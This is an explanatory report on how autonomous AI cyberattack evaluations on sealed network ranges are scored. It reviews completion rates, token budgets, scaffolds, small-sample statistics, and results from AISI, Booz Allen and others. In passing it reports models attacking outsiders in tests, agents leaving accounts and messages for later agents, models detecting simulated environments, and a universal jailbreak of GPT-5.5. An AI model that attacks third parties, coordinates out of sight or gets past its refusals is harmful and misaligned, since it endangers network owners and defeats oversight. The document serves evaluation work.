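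AISI chose conditions likely to provoke attacks on outsiders, much like those of its July incident, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful, though some of the difference may come from skill, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

OpenAI reports a seemingly opposite result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse when it can't finish a hacking task. AISI's conditions are closer to those of a difficult range, so an evaluator planning to run Astra on one should give more weight to AISI's result.

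A model under test may notice that its internet is simulated, because the model writing the replies may invent a website that behaves oddly or a maintainer who is too easily persuaded. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

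## How is a model's movement turned into a score?

A run on a sealed range can produce thousands of commands and log entries, which the evaluator has to reduce to a few numbers. The usual measures can rank the same models differently. The ranking can also depend on choices that have little to do with the model, such as its scaffold and who plans the attack.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | How an evaluator works it out | What it can hide |
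|---|---|---|
| Full completions | Share of runs that reach the final goal | How far the failed runs got |
| Mean steps completed | Average progress along the planted route | Whether any run finished, and which steps were hard |
| Hosts or accounts controlled | Number the agent took over | Whether they brought it closer to the goal |
| Success in at least one of k runs | Whether any of k attempts reached the goal | How often the agent failed |
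| Tokens | Text read and written in each run | Differences in price and speed between models |
| Cost | Price of those tokens | Staff time, computers and failed runs |
| Estimated human time | Hours an expert would need for the same attack | Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse |

Full completions and mean steps work best together. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs and averaged 22 of the range's 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The three full runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but had never finished. If only full completions counted, Opus 4.6 would get the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

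The number of hosts an agent controls is harder to interpret, because it can be the same for an agent that has finished and one that hasn't. On the six-host copy of the battery company's network, an agent that holds the two laptops, the file server and the account server controls four hosts but has no formulas. An agent that finishes by going straight from the laptop through the file server and the maintenance machine to the research server also controls four.

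Scoring an agent by whether it succeeds in any of several runs makes an unreliable agent look strong. Singer and colleagues count a network as solved if the agent captures at least one important host or set of data in any of five trials. An agent with a 20% chance in each trial would pass that test 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). This is a fair measure for an attacker who can retry without risk, but on a monitored network the first failure may alert defenders.

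Singer and colleagues therefore report two other measures, and the same agent scores quite differently on the three. Claude Sonnet 4, using their scaffold Incalmo, solved 37 of 40 networks by the five-trial test. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 of them. It captured every important asset on only 9, even counting assets captured in any of the five trials.

Cost per run also makes an unreliable agent look cheaper than it is. If each run costs $100 and one in four succeeds, each success costs $400 on average. Token counts stay the same when a developer changes its prices, but they are hard to compare between models because different models may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

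The time a person would need to complete a range, such as AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones, gives readers a sense of scale, though it must depend on the person. It is also a poor guide to what will be hard for a model. The agents on the university network had trouble with graphical interfaces that any office worker could use, but a model can read configuration files far faster than a person can.

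AISI also uses human time to track progress, by estimating the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. They also failed so few of the tasks that the estimates for them are very uncertain.

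### Small errors over 32 steps

If an agent's chance of success at each of 32 steps rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of finishing all of them rises from about 19% to about 52% (0.98^32). If every run ends at its first failure, the mean number of steps completed rises from about 15 to about 23. A small improvement at each step can therefore more than double the rate of full completions, so a large rise in that rate doesn't necessarily reflect a large gain in skill.

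This calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that success at one has no effect on the next, but neither is true of a real network. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's credential at the start of half its runs, and no later step in those runs can fail. In the other half, it has a 90% chance of completing each step. Its average chance per step is still 95%, but it finishes about 52% of its runs instead of 19%. Dependence between steps can also lower the score, if an early mistake makes later steps harder.

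The steps in The Last Ones seem to vary in difficulty. If they were equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46% of its runs, and one that averaged 16 would finish about 22%. Mythos Preview averaged 22 but finished 30%, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 but finished none. A few much harder steps late in the range could explain both gaps, but so could chance if the samples are small.

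### What ten runs can show

When an agent succeeds in three of ten runs, 30% is only an estimate of its true success rate. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a proportion p of successes in n runs, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. These are the intervals for some possible results:

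| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |

The middle rows matter because a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, according to The Decoder. The earlier version completed it in three of ten. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The newer version may well be better, but these twenty runs are weak evidence of it.

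More runs would help, but a hundred runs of Zero Energy would cost about $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median and take 64 days if done one after another.

The interval is also valid only if the runs don't affect one another. In AISI's July tests they did, because agents left accounts and messages for later agents to use. The interval also applies to only one model on one range. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that range but little idea of how the model would do on a different company's network.

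### When one early step blocks the rest

Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It stalled in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so it never got to try the industrial steps (The Decoder notes that AISI made this point itself). Its failure therefore wasn't evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten runs. It may have improved at the industrial steps, or it may only have got past the ordinary network.

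The same thing can happen within lateral movement. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of getting from the battery company's laptop to the file server, and a 90% chance of making each of the next two moves. It will finish about 16% of its runs. That score makes it look bad at moving through networks in general, although it is bad at only one move.

An evaluator can find this out by starting runs at several points. She saves one snapshot with the agent on the laptop, another with it on the file server and a third with it on the maintenance machine, then runs the agent ten times from each. The first break-in and a difficult early move no longer affect the result. This also avoids a bias in ordinary runs, where only the more successful attempts reach the later hosts.

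When a test starts the agent at three different points along a route, the evaluator has to decide what the agent should know at each one. An agent that starts on the file server with a list of working credentials has an easier job than one that got there after 40 million tokens of failed logins, though the second agent may have learned something useful on the way. Multiplying the success rates from the three starting points therefore only roughly predicts how often the agent would finish the whole route.

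A model that scores zero also can't be used to measure anything that would lower the score. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares two models on eight MHBench networks, in 60-minute sessions with no defenders. Only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack. The researchers later tested defences against that model, on two networks where it had already completed an attack. The weaker model failed even without defences, so any defence tested against it would have looked perfect.

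### Scoring the difficulty of a whole attack

A completion rate means little without some idea of how hard the range is. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring that difficulty, currently at version 0.5. Test builders apply it before any model attempts the test. They divide the attack into steps and rate each step from 0 to 10 on five abilities: finding flaws, developing exploits, gathering information, avoiding detection and deceiving people. They rate a sixth ability, planning and coordination, once for the whole attack.

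The ratings c for the n = 5 abilities combine into a score for the step:

step score = ln(Σeᶜ − (n − 1))

The subtraction cancels the 1 that an ability rated zero would add. Because of the exponents, the hardest part of a step largely determines its score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2, and one with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula then combines the step scores, with n as the number of steps. The evaluator adds a fifth of the planning rating to get the total.

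Irregular applies this to a ten-step attack that MITRE modelled on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Lateral movement is the hardest step, at 3.4, followed by collecting and removing the data, at 3.0. Planning is rated 4.2, which adds 0.84, and the whole attack scores 5.4. On Irregular's scale, a newcomer to security research can handle anything below 4, while a score from 4 to 6.9 requires an experienced researcher. A newcomer could therefore manage any one of the ten steps, but probably not all ten in order.

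Lateral movement is not one of the six abilities. Irregular counts its difficulty under gathering information and avoiding detection. It explains that it wants to know whether the model can find a password and use it without setting off an alarm, not whether the model can log in to another host with a password it already holds. In the APT29 example, avoiding detection added almost nothing to the lateral movement step.

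One weakness of the method is that the total depends on how the builders divide the attack. If they split a step rated 3.0 into two steps also rated 3.0, its contribution rises to 3.7. An attack with 32 steps rated 3.0 would score 6.4 before planning is counted, although no part of it is difficult. Irregular recommends building each step around one main ability, which makes the division less arbitrary but still leaves room for choice.

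The ratings also describe difficulty for people rather than for models. Irregular defends this choice partly because difficulty for models is a less established idea, and partly because human difficulty lets a reader estimate how much a model would help its user. If a model completes a step that normally needs an expert, a beginner using it gains an expert's ability at that step. SOLVE+ is therefore more useful for judging what a model could do for criminals than for predicting which ranges the model will complete.

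### How much Incalmo changed

Singer and colleagues investigated why Sonnet 4 solved 37 networks with Incalmo and only 3 without it. They broke ten of the attacks into tasks and found that the models carried out between 1% and 30% of them correctly from a command line. The models chose irrelevant tasks, got commands wrong and filled their working memory with unnecessary output.

Next, the researchers removed or replaced parts of Incalmo and tested it on the same ten networks with ten models. With the complete scaffold, each model solved between six and nine networks. When the researchers replaced its five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ones, no model solved any network. When they kept the high-level tasks but removed the models' access to Incalmo's records of hosts and possible routes, the models solved between one and five fewer networks than with the complete scaffold.

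The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, copied every database in the Equifax replica using Incalmo, while the much stronger Sonnet 4, working from a command line, got data from only one database. An evaluator who gave each model a different scaffold could easily conclude that Haiku was the better attacker.

One experiment comes closer to measuring lateral movement alone. Singer and colleagues replaced the specialised programs that carry out Incalmo's tasks with agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and had to work out the commands themselves. They tested this on three networks. The attack failed on all three when they replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the lateral movement program. Sonnet 3.5 could apparently move between hosts well enough if something else handled the scanning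 and the theft of data. Three networks is a very small test, but a single score for the whole attack would not have shown this.

Testing every combination is slow and expensive, so few evaluators do it. In these experiments, a trial lasted up to 75 minutes and cost up to $15. Singer and colleagues calculate that running nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days.

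Newer models need Incalmo less. In an early version of the research, Anthropic reported that without Incalmo, none of the models completed a multistage attack on any of ten networks. By January 2026, Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard tools, according to the post Schneier quotes in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic reports that on the Equifax replica, Sonnet 3.5 misread the situation and gave up, while Sonnet 4.5 followed a deliberate series of steps from scanning to theft. Evaluators therefore have to measure a scaffold's benefit again with each new model.

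### Who writes the plan

An evaluator can also raise a score by telling the agent what to do. *Autonomous Adversary*, the May 2026 study of lateral movement on an isolated Windows network, compared three setups. In the first, a human expert gave the agent an ordered list of tasks. In the second, the agent wrote its own list. In the third, the agent received only the goal and basic facts about its foothold, and had to map the network itself before planning.

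These are the tasks completed in the simpler of two scenarios:

| Model | Expert's plan | Agent's own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | Not reported |

The expert's plan clearly helped the three strongest models, but it also removed much of what a test of lateral movement should measure, because the agent no longer had to find the route. In the second scenario, which required more moves, the best two models completed only six of the plan's ten tasks.

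The columns are not really comparable, because an agent that writes its own plan also sets the total it is marked out of and can raise its percentage by adding easy tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56% with its own plan and 33% with the expert's, but the two plans contained different tasks, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean it did better.

The percentages can mislead about which models reached the target. Working from its own plan, Opus 4.5 completed all but one of its 20 tasks. It failed to obtain an administrator's credential but reached the protected file another way, and the study recorded the run as a 100% success. Sonnet 4.5, working autonomously, completed 80% of its tasks but failed to access the final target. It used 1.25 million tokens, about a fifth of them on one failed attempt to obtain a credential, and took more than three hours. With the expert's plan, it used 129,000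 tokens and took 17 minutes.

Two features of the method make the results less reliable. Every figure comes from a model's best run out of several, so the table shows peak rather than typical performance. The judge that marked each task ran on the same model as the agent, so it may make the same mistakes. The researchers checked every verdict by hand for the runs with an expert's plan, where success is easiest to define, but report no such check for the other two arrangements.

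### Booz Allen's ranking

In September 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. The models had to break into a Windows network and take control of its domain. *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the target as "a live corporate network", which would make the test very unusual.

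Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested models on a range. It refers to a "real network" and a "production-grade enterprise network", but its description of the method places the attacks in "a controlled network environment" where every model faced identical conditions. In an update on 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) called the target a "test network". "Live" seems to mean that the machines were running, not that a company depended on them.

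Booz Allen also calls the network defended. The network had intrusion-detection sensors, and the firm used their records to check what each model had done. Recording an attack doesn't stop it, though. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) found the method unclear on whether anyone was trying to stop the models, and assumed that nobody was.

Each model issued commands from its own machine without a scaffold to help it. Booz Allen scored how far the model got through seven stages, of which lateral movement is the sixth, both with a stolen employee credential and without one. It then averaged this intrusion score with a separate score for finding flaws in software. These are some of the results:

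| Model | Overall score | Intrusion score | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 80 | 86 | Control of the domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 53 | Lateral movement |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 38 | 56 | Control of the domain |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 47 | Control of the domain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 50 | Credential access |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 | 34 | Lateral movement |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 17 | 34 | Credential access |
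| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17 | 34 | Initial access |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 27 | Initial access |

The overall score is a poor measure of lateral movement because half of it comes from an unrelated test. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above Muse Spark 1.1 because it is better at finding flaws, although Muse Spark got further into the network. The intrusion score also doesn't reliably reflect how far a model got. Three models scored 34 after stopping at three different stages, and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GLM-5.2 without getting as far.

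The likely explanation is that the score depends on reliability, while the last column records the furthest point a model ever reached. Four models took control of the domain at least once, yet Booz Allen says only Mythos can complete the attack. Sanabria noticed the same mismatch in a revised version a week later and concluded that a model has to succeed reliably to get full marks. The report doesn't give the points for each stage or the number of runs, so readers can't confirm this. It also leaves out costs, which Sanabria considers the main omission because criminals have little use for an attack that works but costs too much.

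By the October update, the index covered 30 models and Claude Opus 5 had moved into first place, taking full control of the network in every attempt, with and without the credential. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, since it announced the report together with a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). That is a reason to be careful with the firm's prediction that most models will be able to complete the attack within six months, though not a reason to doubt the logs.

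One of Booz Allen's own results did the most to undermine the ranking. When its researchers gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness, their term for a scaffold, Sonnet's performance "rivaled" that of Mythos. Constantin identifies Sonnet as the model ranked 15th. Booz Allen describes this kind of software as relatively simple and inexpensive. But the firm publishes no score for Sonnet with the harness, so it is unclear whether Sonnet matched Mythos in every attempt or only in its best one.

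It is also unclear which problem the harness fixed. Sonnet may have lacked the memory and tools to complete a long attack, as the models on MHBench did. Or it may have refused parts of the task, since Booz Allen found that a model can refuse an attack in one configuration and carry it out in another. For example, OpenAI's general model refused a request for a stealthy attack that its cyber-tuned version accepted. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack requests in the October tests, where Booz Allen had no privileged access to them. A low intrusion score for either model would show that its safeguards worked under those conditions, but would not measure how well it could move through a network without them.

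## How far have models got on ranges with a planted route?

AISI has tested successive models on the same planted route, The Last Ones, so its results are better evidence of progress than a one-off ranking like Booz Allen's. In February 2026 the best model averaged about half of the route's 32 steps, even with the largest token budget. By July the strongest models were finishing the whole route in most of their runs.

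### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 hosts in four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the route's 32 steps into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

TechInformed outlines the steps, which the agent has to complete in a largely fixed order. It first explores the network and exploits web software, then steals credentials, and then moves laterally. Next it reverse-engineers a program (works out what the program does without its source code) and exploits a command-and-control system, which is software for directing other machines remotely. Finally, it compromises the system that builds and releases the company's software, and copies the data out.

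Only one of these stages is called lateral movement, but the later ones probably also involve it under MITRE's definition, since the agent still has to reach new machines on the way to the database. A completed run therefore shows that a model can move through this network. An average number of steps is harder to interpret, because some of the steps are web attacks or reverse engineering.

The steps also take very different amounts of work. AISI's March paper estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole route, and about 6 of those hours for the first 22 steps. That works out at roughly 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. An agent that stops after step 22 has completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work. (AISI raised its estimate for the whole route to 20 hours in April, so these times are rough.)

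Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, has only seven steps, fewer than The Last Ones, but it was harder for every model to finish.

### Eighteen months of models

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. No model finished the route. The best single run, which had a larger token budget, completed 22 steps.

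On Cooling Tower, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third. This was an improvement on earlier models, which Folkerts and colleagues found could not reliably complete any steps.

Most of these averages come from small samples. In a chart AISI published in April, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex are based on 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens, but only five each beyond that. The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of one or two steps between neighbouring models would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

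### What ten times the tokens bought

Folkerts and colleagues also found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needs more money to get this gain, but no extra skill.

The researchers describe the relationship as log-linear, which means that each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor, the average rises by about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so ten times the tokens added about 6.2 steps. For a budget of T million tokens, that gives

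average steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(T/10)

Each doubling of the token budget adds a little under two steps but costs more than the last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that rate, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens costs about $8.50 more, and going from 50 million to 100 million costs about $42.50 more.

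If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens, costing about $850, to average 22 steps. This extrapolates to ten times the largest budget AISI used, and the gains must eventually level off because the route has only 32 steps.

Extra tokens help because they give an agent time to explore, notice a mistake and try something else. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many models' performance used to level off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from failures. In tests with Irregular on shorter hacking tasks, AISI found that models released in November 2025 made better use of large budgets than earlier ones. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, so its results don't show whether a larger budget would have helped.

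A small token budget can also prevent a model from finishing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with 100 million tokens could run an agent once with all of them or ten times with 10 million each. On the evidence so far, the ten short runs would produce no completions, while a single long run by Mythos Preview would have about a 30% chance of success.

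The 30 million figure fits a pattern that AISI found in shorter tasks, where the fewest tokens any agent needed grew with the time a person would take. The growth was proportional or slightly slower (a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1). If an hour of expert work took an agent 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would take between about 16 million (2 × 20^0.7) and 40 million (2 × 20).

A budget can also be too large. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult short tasks, the cost per success fell at first as they raised the token limit, then rose again. By then, the extra tokens mostly went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake or were following a dead end. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should still pay for these runs, but a criminal would probably stop them earlier and start again.

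### The first completed runs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, on 7 April 2026. It finished the range in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, as many as the best single run in the March paper. Opus 4.6 was only two months older and had the same 100-million-token limit, so neither a larger token budget nor a long gap between releases explains the improvement.

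OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached about the same level. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it had finished two of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put the figure at three, without explaining the change. With so few runs, a difference of one hardly affects the comparison.

More importantly, a second developer's model could finish the route within weeks of the first. This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview succeeded because of something peculiar to Anthropic's training, such as practice on similar networks. The short gap also left defenders less time to prepare before other models caught up.

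After a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, AISI pointed out that its estimate of what the best models can do can change with later checkpoints of a model, even without a new release. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore be relying on an out-of-date score, even though both have the same name.

### Getting through Cooling Tower

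GPT-5.5 failed to complete Cooling Tower for the same reason as the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 got stuck on the ordinary computing steps that lead to the industrial equipment, not on the control system itself.

Those early steps are the most useful part of the range for testing lateral movement, because they test whether an agent can get from an ordinary network to machines that control physical equipment. Both models could finish The Last Ones at least some of the time, but neither could get through the shorter approach to Cooling Tower's equipment. Success on one planted route was therefore a poor predictor of success on another, even though the same institute built both ranges and neither range had an active defender.

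The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did three times. Two months earlier, the March paper had reported a best result of three steps out of seven.

### A model that anyone can download

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 run on servers that their developers control. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it on their own machines. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and published the weights later.

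AISI tested Kimi K3 with the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to the institute. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. These are the main published averages for the range:

| Model | Token limit | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Completed runs |
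|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 million | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's one success makes it look further ahead of Opus 4.6 than it probably is. Its other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6 averaged over ten. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so Opus 4.6 may have been just as able to finish. On this range, the best open model seems to have been about five months behind the closed ones, within the four-to-seven-month gap AISI had measured for earlier open models.

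Early progress on a range can be misleading. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model of the previous month, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It would have ranked first on a range that ended at step 7. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better scaffold could help with planning but might do little for a missing skill.

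Cheaper models let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. AISI estimates that a full-length run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the $85 that one Opus 4.6 run costs, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. If each run had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 76% (1 − 0.98^71). But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more runs won't help if they all stop at the same obstacle.

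Kimi K3 is also easier to misuse than its place in the table suggests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can therefore use roughly the ability that the two institutes measured. Running it privately requires expensive hardware because it has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), but a criminal could rent the hardware.

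The safeguards on closed models are not completely reliable either. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got past its refusals of every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safety system, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked. OpenAI can keep improving its safeguards or block an account, but Moonshot has no such control over copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

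### One route, nearly used up

By July, the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI also report, without naming them, that four publicly released closed models had finished the route, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. If those two also averaged about 28.5 steps, their unsuccessful runs must have ended between steps 20 and 23 on average. Most of these failures would then have happened in the middle and later parts of the route, before the last few steps.

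The best models therefore have little room left to improve their results on The Last Ones. Suppose one model has a 99% chance of completing each step and another 99.9%, and every run ends at its first failure. The first would finish about 72% of its runs and the second about 97%, so in ten runs each they would typically finish seven and ten. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more completions in about a fifth of such comparisons. On a route of 200 steps, the first model would finish 13% of its runs and the second 82%, so ten runs each would usually show which was better.

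A harder problem is that The Last Ones is a single route, so more runs would not show how well a model does when credentials are in less convenient places or when crossing between two subnets requires exploiting a different kind of weakness. Kimi K3 finished a similar share of the RangeBench routes when Jiang and colleagues gave it only an entry address and a goal, but the similarity is probably a coincidence because those routes are much shorter.

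AISI's March paper described the range publicly, so later models could also score higher because they saw that description in training. Mythos Preview probably finished most of its training before the paper appeared, so this is a better reason to doubt small improvements after spring 2026 than to doubt the first completions.

Even with these limits, the results show that models can do more than solve isolated hacking puzzles. Several models from different developers have sustained an attack across a network without a person directing each step, although the network had weak defences and a route that its builders knew would work. I find the speed of the change more informative than any one completion rate. The best model available in February completed half the route on average, and by July an open model that was about as good was available.

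In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI has since built a series of harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route.

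## What happens when no route is planted?

AISI designed and secured Zero Energy as the network of a fictional company, and the models had to find a way through it that the builders didn't know about. Success on such a range is stronger evidence of ability than completing The Last Ones, but failure is much harder to interpret.

### What a planted route guarantees

Builders who plant a route know that an agent can reach the goal and roughly how hard each step is, so a failure must come from the model, its scaffold or its token budget. But they can plant only weaknesses they know about, and those usually appear in models' training data. Completing a planted route shows that an agent can recognise familiar weaknesses and use them in a workable order. Attackers often need no more than that, because many companies leave such weaknesses in place. But administrators at a well-run company have already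 removed the weaknesses they know about, so an intruder has to find one they missed.

If nobody planted a route, there may not be one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a route exists and, independently, a 50% chance that the model could find a route if there were one. The model then fails every run. With a planted route, she could conclude that the model almost certainly lacks the ability, at least with that scaffold and budget. Without a planted route, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to 33% (0.25/0.75), because there may have been no route to find. Further runs with the same model would hardly change that figure.

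The evaluator also has to guess how hard the range is before any model tries it. She can count hosts and list defences, but the difficulty depends on the easiest route through the network, which she doesn't know.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a threat-modelled company network. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system and how, then designing defences to match. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security architecture.

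Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. That is some evidence that the range was hard, but a design review mostly covers the plan of a network and can easily miss a mistake made while setting up the machines.

Several of Zero Energy's protections address weaknesses that helped the intruder at the battery company. He got into the maintenance machine with a credential that an IT administrator had left on the file server. Zero Energy has a dedicated workstation for its most powerful accounts, so their credentials are less likely to end up on ordinary machines. Its hosts sign or encrypt internal traffic, which makes logins harder to intercept and messages harder to alter. The range also has single sign-on, where one login covers many services,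 and endpoint protection on its hosts.

The agents received only their objective. To prove that they controlled the research domain, they had to recover the password hash of its built-in Administrator account, Help Net Security reports. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that the system stores for checking logins. Evaluators can confirm a success by comparing the agent's answer with the correct hash, without knowing in advance how an agent might achieve it.

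### Every completed run or none

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. AISI says the fault was unrelated to the test, so leaving that run out is fair, and counting it as a failure would still give a success rate of 92%. By the Wilson interval, even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 76%, and 11 in 11 with any rate above about 74%.

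Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time and cost were roughly three times as high. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with making one. The time human experts need to get through the same network would be a much better comparison.

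The runs were probably independent of one another. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, which is too short for twelve such runs in a row, so it must have run several at once, presumably on separate copies of the range. It also gave the agents no internet access, so they could not help one another through public websites, as agents had in July.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would have meant little if AISI had tested it alone, but the Astra models' success showed that a route existed. In the earlier example, knowing this would lower the chance that the failing model had the ability from 33% to almost nothing. The conclusion still applies only to the test's conditions, because AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

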